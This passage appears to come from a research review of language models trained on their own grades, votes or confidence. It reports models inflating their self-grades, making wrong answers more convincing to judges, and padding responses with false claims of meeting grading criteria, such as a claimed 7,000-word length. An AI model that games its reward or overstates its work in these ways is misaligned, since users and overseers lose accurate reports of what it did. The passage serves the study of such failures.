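| Summarisation | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

The self-graded and honest conditions use the same grading prompt and differ only in whether a high grade is rewarded. The comparison therefore isolates the effect described by the previous section's lemma, and the effect is in the predicted direction.

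The inflation of 0.55 in the honest condition needs a separate explanation. The true score sets the reward there, but training never compares the model's grade with that score. A poor summary makes whatever grade followed it less likely, whether 0.9 or 0.1, so accurate grading is not favored over inaccurate grading. If the model starts out grading generously, the 500 rounds of training do not correct this.

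The way summaries are scored also widens the gap. Africa and Ting used ROUGE, which automatically counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that gives its summary 0.75 could be judging its quality fairly even when the ROUGE score is 0.20.

This mismatch affects both conditions, so it largely cancels when we subtract one from the other. The remaining difference of 0.37 reflects both higher grades and worse summaries. If summaries in the honest condition scored about 0.20, as they did in the control condition, then the average grade was about 0.75 in the honest condition and about 0.97 in the self-graded one. On these rounded figures, higher grades would account for about 0.22 of the difference and worse summaries for about 0.15, which is more than a third of the apparent increase in overclaiming.

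Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarisation because the task is ambiguous, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. A simpler explanation is that the model scored worst on summarisation, so a false grade could raise its reward the most. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because summarisation was both the most ambiguous task and the lowest-scoring.

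Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic too, but its accuracy stayed at about 75%. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat correct answers and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in the self-graded condition, so it seems more likely that Mistral stayed accurate because single-digit sums are easy.

These experiments used small models and short runs, and writing a higher number is about the simplest way to cheat. In a post that shares the paper's title, Africa and Ting call the problem "not presently a huge concern", because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They worry more about future systems that train continuously without supervision. They also expect that two models grading each other would inflate the grades if the tasks were hard enough.

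### Self-play that makes wrong answers more convincing

Zhou's experiments reward the answer instead of the grade. Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, answered 128 GSM8K questions per round, four times each. The same model then judged its answers without seeing reference solutions, and Zhou used DPO to train it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, as mentioned in the previous section. Zhou measured both on 1,319 test questions, and three runs with different random seeds gave closely matching results.

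Training also changed the model that did the judging, so this rise could have come from a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original model to judge answers from before and after training. On a smaller set of 128 questions, this judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, whose judge was initially stricter, the share accepted rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers that passed were neatly set out but contained faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than before training, so a bias toward long answers doesn't explain the result.

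A control run used the same algorithm and questions but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. When the reward was the judge's verdict instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so preference training alone didn't cause the inflated pass rate.

Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after self-play. When Zhou had such models judge wrong answers from before and after self-play, acceptance rose from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose only from 48% to 57%, but acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so after self-play that judge was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

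A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that had to agree unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-play and, averaged over three runs, 65% afterwards. When Zhou made the panel's verdict the training reward, matters got worse. Its acceptance of wrong answers went from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel went from 56% to 85%, with no change in accuracy. Replacing a model's own verdict with the verdicts of other models is therefore not enough if those models also judge how plausible an answer looks. (Having the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better, as a later section explains.)

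Picking the answer that a model rates highest can produce a similar gap without any training. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then picked the program that the model rated highest for each problem. The chosen programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt. The gap between the share of programs that the model judged correct and the share that passed the tests grew from 20 percentage points to 59.

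The wording of the judging prompt could reverse the direction of the error. When Llama-3.1-8B selected from the same programs, it underrated its choices by 11 points with a strict prompt and overrated them by 72 points with a lenient one.

Inflation did not happen in every run. Zhou ran the self-play loop on Gemma-3-12B five times, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell, by about five points in one and one point in the other. Chance in sampling and training therefore determined whether the model found answers that exploited the judge, so any single self-reward run is weak evidence, whether or not its pass rate inflates.

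### Where the gap stayed small

Zhou's main result comes from a model that could not reason properly. Zhou turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a brief trace, in order to lower its accuracy without changing the questions. The judge had little room to think either. Its reply could contain at most 256 tokens, in a format that listed the score before the explanation. Other conditions gave much smaller gaps:

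| Task and conditions | Trained on its own verdicts? | Accuracy before training | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reasoning suppressed | Yes | 21% | 74 points |
| Variants of school mathematics, with reasoning | Yes | 84% | 9 points |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Yes | 89% | −4 points |
| Hard competition mathematics, with reasoning | No | 64% | 9 points |
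| Programming, with reasoning | No | 30% | 28 points |

Reasoning shrank the gap between pass rate and accuracy mainly by reducing errors. After self-play with reasoning enabled, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers on the mathematics variants, but only about one answer in six was wrong. A strict judge also helped. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, and its gap grew less during self-play.

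These results fit the accounting in the previous section, where the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. They also mean that the jump from 72% to 94% is better evidence about problems near the limit of a model's ability, and does not predict the result for a reasoning model on problems it can mostly solve.

None of Zhou's training runs used a model that reasons freely but still fails most of the time. The programming experiment comes closest, with a 28-point gap before any optimisation and a larger one under selection. But selecting from 16 finished programs can only favour errors the model already makes, whereas training can make those errors more common or produce new ones. The untested case matters because developers have the most to gain from training on problems their reasoning models can't yet solve.

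### Moral arguments, where no answer key exists

Measuring the gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth requires an answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, studied a task without one. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then compared every pair in both orders. A comparison counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward.

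The researchers first tested the judge on pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, its choice matched people's preference 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy on the pairs it could decide both before and after training did not change. However, the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 34% to 47%.

The trained model sounded surer of itself. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer hedged replies. On ambiguous moral choices, swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its judgment did not improve to match:

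- When the model heard a dispute from each side in turn, it sided with both narrators about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).
- It accepted a user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.
- It identified the moral of a fable correctly 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%.

The fables come closest here to a test with ground truth. The drop of about three points is small, but larger than sampling of the questions would explain. The reward depends on comparisons between arguments, so the model could not increase its reward by rating every argument highly. The result therefore shows confidence rising without accuracy, not overclaiming in the strict sense.

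It is also unclear how much of the change comes from self-judging. Two variants of the training produced the same overall pattern, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version only once and never trained against a fixed or outside judge. Rewarding good arguments might make a model sound more decisive no matter who judges them. With four chosen examples in its prompt and no training, the original model went even further in this direction, reversing its verdict in only 2.1% of cases but accepting the user's framing in 29%.

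### From an inflated grade to a false claim

An inflated grade and a false report of success both overstate how good the model's work is, but they appear in different places. Africa and Ting's models wrote a number in response to a grading prompt, in text that no user would normally see. Such a model could learn to write 1.0 there and leave its ordinary replies unchanged, or it could learn a broader habit of describing its work as successful whenever the subject comes up. Both would earn the same reward, so a rising grade doesn't show which one the model has learned. Africa and Ting report no test of what their trained models said about their work outside the grading prompt.

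In Zhou's experiments, self-play changed the answers themselves, which a user would read. A wrong answer that looks right can mislead a user as badly as a false report, but it is an ordinary error unless it also misstates what the model did. Zhou did not count statements about what the model did, such as "I checked this".

The two behaviours merged in a recent experiment that used a separate judge. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on science questions, with the larger Qwen3-32B scoring each response against a list of criteria. They first trained one model to imitate answers from a stronger model that could see the criteria, then trained it on the judge's scores. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75% of its responses for references to the criteria or praise of their own correctness, structure or length. One response to a physics question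 stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge rescore the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims. The model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. About half of its apparent success had come from responses that claimed to include the required content but didn't.

A second model trained against the same kind of judge, but it had first learned from the stronger model's word-by-word predictions on drafts it had written itself, rather than by copying finished answers. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and the stricter scoring lowered its result only from 0.894 to 0.889. A judge that could be fooled was therefore not enough to produce the false claims, and what the model had learned beforehand also mattered, as one would expect if reinforcement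 mostly amplifies what a model already writes.

A different model did the judging, so this was not self-reward. But the sentence that earned the reward was also a false statement to the reader, so learning to earn the reward meant learning to overclaim. A model that judges its own answers and gives credit for unsupported claims would create the same incentive. When the model grades its answers in a separate prompt, it is less certain that learning to inflate the grades would also lead it to overclaim to users. Researchers could test this by training one model on its own grades and another on grades from an answer key, then comparing what each model tells users about its work with what it actually did.

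## Experiments that reward confidence or agreement

A model rewarded for agreement among its own answers cannot inflate its grade, because it never states one. It can still give the same answer more often, which raises its reward without making it better at the task. Several groups have run this kind of training long enough to see both gains and failures, mostly on mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew but did not use in the reward.

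### Training on the majority answer

In the main experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that saw extra mathematics during pretraining. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems, 512 in all.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout. Rollouts without a readable answer get no vote, and a problem drops out if none of its rollouts has one.
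3. The most common answer to each problem becomes its pseudo-label, and only rollouts that match it earn a reward.
4. The model's parameters change once, and the updated model starts again on 16 more problems.

The labels come from the votes of the latest version of the model, so unlike a fixed answer key, they change as the model changes. An update that makes the model's answers more uniform also makes the next votes more uniform.

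The researchers trained on three problem sets and tested on separate competition problems. When they trained on either 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark or 919 from past AIME competitions, test accuracy peaked at roughly double the starting model's, about the same level as training on true labels reached.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems, mainly from a website for competition mathematics. Test accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked between about 400 and 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level the true-label run eventually reached. It then fell, while the true-label run kept improving. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once.

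As accuracy fell, the self-reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering 1 to every problem. One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is eight. Before training, the model had worked out the range of possible squares and started to test them for divisibility. After 1,200 steps, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward, because every vote is unanimous.

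Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used its true answers to find the step at which accuracy peaked. This small sample was enough, because accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. The held-out answers never entered the reward, but the method still depended on them to decide when to stop. The self-reward could not have replaced them, because it was still rising when training should have stopped. A sudden jump in divergence might show when to stop without any labels, though in these runs it came only as accuracy began to fall.

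A second remedy was to have the starting model vote once on every problem and use the resulting answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The fixed labels differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answers 1 gets almost no reward.

The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers could select these problems without labels by choosing those on which the starting model's answers agreed most often. Accuracy held up through three passes and came close to that of training with true labels on the full set. The average self-reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so making the answers more uniform could raise it only slightly. Longer training might still cause a collapse, as it did on the MATH problems after more than two passes. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, also collapsed on the full DAPO set.

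### How confidence rewards fail

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four certainty rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model, on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward. All five rewards favour confident output, but they led to different failures:

| Reward | What earns more | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
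| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole output | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

The answers are short because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token output has a probability of about 0.35, and a 100-token output about 0.00003. A model trained on this reward can therefore gain far more by leaving out its reasoning than by improving it.

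Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on length but rewards padding. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, then repeats a phrase for another 900 tokens at 0.99 each. The typical (geometric mean) probability per token rises from 0.90 to 0.98, although the extra text adds nothing to the solution.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the size of the update batches, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts. These choices changed when performance fell, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stabilising choices combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

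They conclude that collapse is inevitable with this kind of reward. Their evidence is strong for this small model on this dataset, but weaker for a general law. In one of their comparisons, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had further trained on reasoning examples kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout a majority-vote run. With an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero within 200 steps. The first model might still have collapsed with more training, but the difference between the two is large.

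In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that the starting model mattered. They tried both kinds of reward on 1,024 problems at a time. Self-certainty caused collapse in every setting they tested. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a version of Qwen with extra mathematical pretraining. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

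Two rollouts from step 846 of that run show a different kind of collapse from the one on DAPO. One question was how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole and correctly got 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other question was about the top speed of a wheel with friction. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both rollouts received the full reward of 1.0 because all the other rollouts for those questions also ended in 0.

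The model could evidently still solve these problems. The vote counts only final answers, so the model had learned to end otherwise sound reasoning with the same stock answer. Someone who looked only at its final answers would conclude that it had lost its knowledge of chemistry.

Rahman and colleagues also got majority-vote training to work on a model where it had failed, by preparing the model differently. They further trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority-vote training then improved its test accuracy, but not when the fine-tuning examples contained only the final solutions to the same problems. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning starts.

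### What training on one problem changes

Averages over thousands of problems can hide whether training corrects a model's mistakes or only makes it more confident in the answers it already gives. He and colleagues therefore trained their small model on single problems, using 25 picked at random from MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. They ran 100 rounds on each problem with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. At each stage they checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most probable next token.

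On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong and the model only became more confident in it, as the sharpening theorem would predict. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the highest-confidence rollout was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong, so the reward favoured the better solution.

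If training mostly amplifies what a model already does, the time it takes to go wrong should depend on the starting model. He and colleagues propose using this time to choose which models are worth training on true labels. They run majority-vote training and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key. It approaches zero when every rollout gives the same wrong answer, because the vote then gives each one a reward of 1 and the key would give 0.

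In tests on seven models from three families, models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true labels. Time to collapse predicted those gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in one attempt and in 256. Measuring it also used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true labels.

The evidence has two weaknesses. With the fastest settings, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four took between 112 and 195 steps, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no ground truth, but their definition of reward accuracy requires it. Although the training uses no labels, the test for collapse compares the training rewards with true ones.

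### Small training sets and an exception

The number of training problems made a sharper difference than most of the settings. He et al. trained the same model with majority voting on random DAPO subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the smaller sets got as much total training as the larger ones, and each problem in the 32-problem set came up 600 times. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across all three random seeds tested.

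This result is surprising, because repetition gives training more chances to reinforce a wrong vote. He and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing how it handles the rest. As evidence, they report that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a complementary explanation from a run on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's rollouts soon agreed on nearly every problem. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, the update has nothing to reinforce, so training stalls before the model learns to give every problem the same answer. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so the pressure towards uniform answers continues.

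A stall can also limit the gains. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 30 problems, once with votes and once with true answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes and soon hit its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while true answers raised it to 62.7%. (The second run learned from the answers to its own test, so it shows an upper limit and not a fair comparison.)

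Small sets are not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* includes a run that collapsed on just the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer approached 100%, but the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed near zero. The model therefore trained almost entirely on wrong answers, and its test accuracy fell to zero.

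The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right only 0.8% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its wrong answers varied at first, but by the end it was repeating the same ones. A limit of 128 problems therefore does not protect a model that can solve almost none of them, though it may protect one that can solve some.

The same paper compares several methods across five models and six test sets, reporting each run's final result rather than its best. Of the 30 runs with a certainty reward based on entropy, 11 collapsed before the end, compared with only three of the runs with ordinary majority voting. Some of the other runs also did badly. On the mathematics section of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, majority voting lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what a model would score by choosing the same letter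 every time.

### How wrong votes can still help

These failures make it harder to explain why training on votes works as well as it does early on. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems that they chose because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on two separate competition tests had gone up.

The researchers saw something similar when they trained on single problems. Training on any one of six problems for which the most confident rollout was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. This result is weaker than it sounds, because those were the two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the researchers already knew that greater confidence helped on them.

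Rahman and colleagues got a comparable result by replacing the correct answers to a chosen share of the training problems with the model's most common wrong answer to each. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with as many as 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

Wilson and colleagues give the same explanation as the section on theory. All the problems in a batch change the same parameters, so errors that point in unrelated directions largely cancel. The simplest case is random errors in an answer key. Suppose each reward flips with a probability of 30%. A correct rollout then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the average update is 40% of its normal size but points the same way.

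To test this, they took one set of rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and calculated how different rewards would change the model. They compared the direction of each average update with that of the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Rollouts with the wrong reward | Alignment with true labels |
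|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels with random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels with flips that depend on length | 10% | 0.77 |
| True labels with flips that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels with flips that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |

The flips in the last three rows follow a rule that marks the longest correct rollouts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This pushes the model towards shorter answers on every problem, so the errors add up. These errors do more damage at a rate of 10% than random errors do at 20%.

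Certainty rewards also favour the same kind of output on every problem. After Wilson and colleagues corrected for length, self-certainty had an alignment of 0.97 on this model, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. This tendency may partly explain why certainty rewards collapsed more often than votes in the experiments above.

The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in two 20-step runs, one with votes and one with true labels. Both runs used the same 256 problems at each step. They tested both versions on MATH-500. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. Vote training corrected 13 of those, about three times as many as would change through chance in sampling, and made about three of the 68 right answers wrong. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so the corrections must have come from training on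 other problems.

In the same comparison, training on votes mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more reliably. Across all of MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with votes and by 26 with true labels. The accuracy of a 64-rollout vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Vote training therefore gave nearly all of the single-attempt gain that true labels gave, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers.

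Errors that cancel within a batch can still add up over a whole run. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from different steps pointed very slightly in the same direction, so their sum grew faster than the sum of independent errors would have, though much more slowly than the useful part of the updates. Over the 20 steps, the gap between the average vote reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points, while with true labels it stayed at 9 or 10. The share of rollouts with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20.

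The vote run ended after 5,120 problems. On DAPO, accuracy peaked only after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the vote run may have been too short to show a collapse. This comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differed.

The two sets of results would be consistent with each other if errors that start out scattered converge on stock answers such as 0 and 1. On a hard problem, 32 rollouts might give 25 different answers, and four rollouts that answer 1 could be enough to win the vote. That win would make the model slightly more likely to answer 1 on other problems, where 1 could then win more votes. Unlike ordinary mistakes, these errors would all push the model toward the same answer. This would also explain why training collapses sooner on harder datasets, where votes are more divided. The explanation is a conjecture, because neither Shafayat and colleagues nor Wilson and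 colleagues report how often stock answers won votes before a collapse.

If it is right, fixed labels help by keeping those wins out of later votes, but they may also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the update that true labels would have. Shafayat and colleagues, who trained for longer, found no loss in final accuracy.

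### Confidence and statements of success

In the clearest failures, the model's agreement with itself approached 100% while its accuracy was at or near zero. This is a problem for anyone who judges a model's reliability by asking the same question several times. Agreement among answers is often useful evidence that they are right, but after this kind of training it may only show that training rewarded agreement. The experiments measured confidence by this agreement or by the model's token probabilities. They did not ask the model to state how sure it was, so they don't show what happens to statements like "I am 95% confident".

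They also don't test statements about completed work. Each task ended in a single answer, which the researchers scored as right or wrong. The models had no files to review or tests to run, so there was no log to compare with a report. The collapsed outputs are not overclaims either. A response that reads "espionage" and 1 contains no claim about how the model reached its answer. The sucrose solution contradicts itself, but it doesn't describe a check that never took place.

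The period before a collapse, when the solutions are still fluent and many are correct, matters more for overclaiming. Majority voting can spread or suppress a sentence such as "I checked this by substitution" through hitchhiking, but the studies do not count such sentences. The closest measure is a test by Rahman and colleagues, in which another language model judges whether a solution's reasoning supports its final answer. This test would probably flag a solution that calculates 68.4 grams but gives 0 as its final answer, though it could easily pass a sound solution that mentions a check the model never made.

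Certainty rewards affect the wording more directly, because every token counts towards the score. He et al. cite earlier research that attributes the later decline under these rewards to the loss of transitional words that support reasoning, at points where the model is unsure how to continue. Losing words such as "wait" or "however" could make a solution sound more certain and also remove the places where the model would have caught a mistake. Stock assurances may instead become more common. Once a model has written "I have double-checked", the next few words are easy to predict, so a reward for average certainty could favour the phrase for the same reason that it favours repetition.

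## Experiments in which the model also sets its own problems

Most of the training runs described so far used problems that people had collected, but self-play systems can generate their own. A proposer writes the problems, a solver answers them, and reinforcement learning usually trains both roles, which typically start as the same language model. The solver earns reward for answers that count as correct, and the proposer for problems of useful difficulty, because the solver learns very little from problems it always or never gets right.

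The system measures a problem's difficulty by having the solver try it several times and counting the successes. The verdict on each attempt therefore determines the solver's reward and also influences which problems the proposer sets next. A wrong verdict can teach the solver a wrong answer and distort the later choice of problems.

The name "self-play" covers methods that differ widely in this respect. Running code decides success in Absolute Zero, and the solver's majority vote decides it in R-Zero. SPIN, an older method, uses human-written answers as the target. G-Zero, a newer one, favours whatever the model writes when it has a hint. (In Zhou's self-play runs, the model judged its own answers to problems that people had written.)

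### Absolute Zero: running code decides

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose and to solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees part of the puzzle and must supply the rest, which may be the output, an input that leads to a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples.

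For instance, the proposer might write a program that multiplies two numbers and give it 17 and 24, for which Python returns 408. If the solver answers 398 six times and 408 twice, only the two correct answers receive the full reward. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, in this case 0.75, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. This formula gives the highest rewards for puzzles that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875.

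Before a puzzle enters training, Python checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain unsafe packages and gives the same output when run twice. The last check isn't perfect, since a program that outputs a random coin flip would pass it half the time.

The method raised the average mathematics score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters from 23.9% to 39.1%, and its coding score from 56.6% to 61.6%, without any human-written training problems. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to solve puzzles rather than to set them. In a test on the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, training only the solver produced 5.6 of the 7.0 points that the full method gained.

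Running code guarantees that the answers are correct, but not that the puzzles are useful. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked both roles over nine rounds on the same three types of puzzle. Rewards gradually rose, but the paper warns that rewards can rise even while the generated tasks become unstable or degenerate.

### R-Zero: the solver's vote decides

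Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop for mathematics that needs no code execution. Two copies of one model, called the Challenger and the Solver, take turns to train. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the frozen Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger earns most when half of the answers agree with the most common one, and it pays a penalty for similar questions in the same batch.
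2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver answers each of them ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree enter the training set. The Solver trains on them for 15 steps and earns reward for matching the pseudo-labels.

If p is the share of answers that agree, the Challenger's reward before penalties is 1 − 2|p − ½|. In the 17 × 24 example, six of eight rollouts answer 398, so p is 0.75 and the reward is 0.5. The Solver then trains towards the pseudo-label, 398. If seven of the eight rollouts answer 398 after this training, the Challenger's reward for the question drops to 0.25, and the question now looks too easy for the training set. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward would also drop after successful training, but only because the solver had learned to answer 408. R-Zero cannot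 distinguish a question that the Solver has mastered from one that it has learned to answer incorrectly, so it stops training on both.

The reward also fails to distinguish hard questions from those that are ambiguous or have no answer. Either kind can split the vote, and the Challenger gets the same reward for both.

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against answers from two stronger models. For the Solver with 4 billion parameters, label accuracy fell in every round:

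| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Solver's average score on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6% |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5% |

The two reference models give figures up to 14 points apart, and either could be wrong about hard questions, but both sets of figures decline steadily. One reason for the decline is that the questions became harder. Graded against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from the end of the first round got 59% of that round's questions right and 47% of the third round's.

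Test scores rose for three rounds even as the labels got worse, much as scores rose in the earlier experiments with wrong votes on fixed problems. In the researchers' own comparison, R-Zero also scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher than Absolute Zero on mathematics across four models. Absolute Zero trained on code and R-Zero on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two kinds of verdict, but it does show a loop can do well for a while without an external check.

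The reason the scores eventually fell is less clear. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause, because the models did not start to decline at the same level of label accuracy. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving when 49% of its labels were right.

I don't find this very convincing. The smallest model lost only 0.2 points in the second round, which could easily be noise. Its first clear drop, of 2.1 points, came in the third round, when 51% of its labels were right. A model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 2.2 points in that round, with 52% of its labels right. The largest model lost 2.6 points in the fourth round, with 42% right. Larger models may tolerate more wrong labels. The figures also can't show that the labels caused the drops, since anything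 else that got worse from round to round would fit them equally well.

Results were worse when one model both set and solved the problems. Label accuracy started at 63% and fell to 33% by the third round, and test scores peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it has set itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but the model's overconfidence can't change the answer it is graded against.

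*Survive or Collapse* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong verdicts do extra damage in self-play. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training on fixed problems should eventually eliminate errors if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But when *Survive or Collapse* tested noisy verdicts in a self-play loop, performance on the kind of task used in training collapsed at a noise level of 0.40, even though verdicts still carry some information at any level below 1. The paper attributes the collapse to feedback, in which wrong verdicts let bad problems into the training data and those problems change what the proposer writes next.

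*Survive or Collapse* found that a strict filter on the training data prevented collapse with every reward it tested, and that no reward prevented collapse without the filter. R-Zero's filter is much weaker, because it checks only how much the answers agree. Even so, removing it cut the gain on general reasoning tests from 4.8 points to less than half a point.

### SPIN: human answers as the target

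SPIN (2024) is grouped with these methods but carries less of their risk, because people supply both the problems and the answers. The current model writes an answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the human answer relative to the model's. The updated model then repeats the process with new answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes SPIN as the start of the line of work that led to Absolute Zero and R-Zero, and notes a proof that it converges to the distribution of the human data. The model ends up writing as the people did, so the human answers also limit how good it can get.

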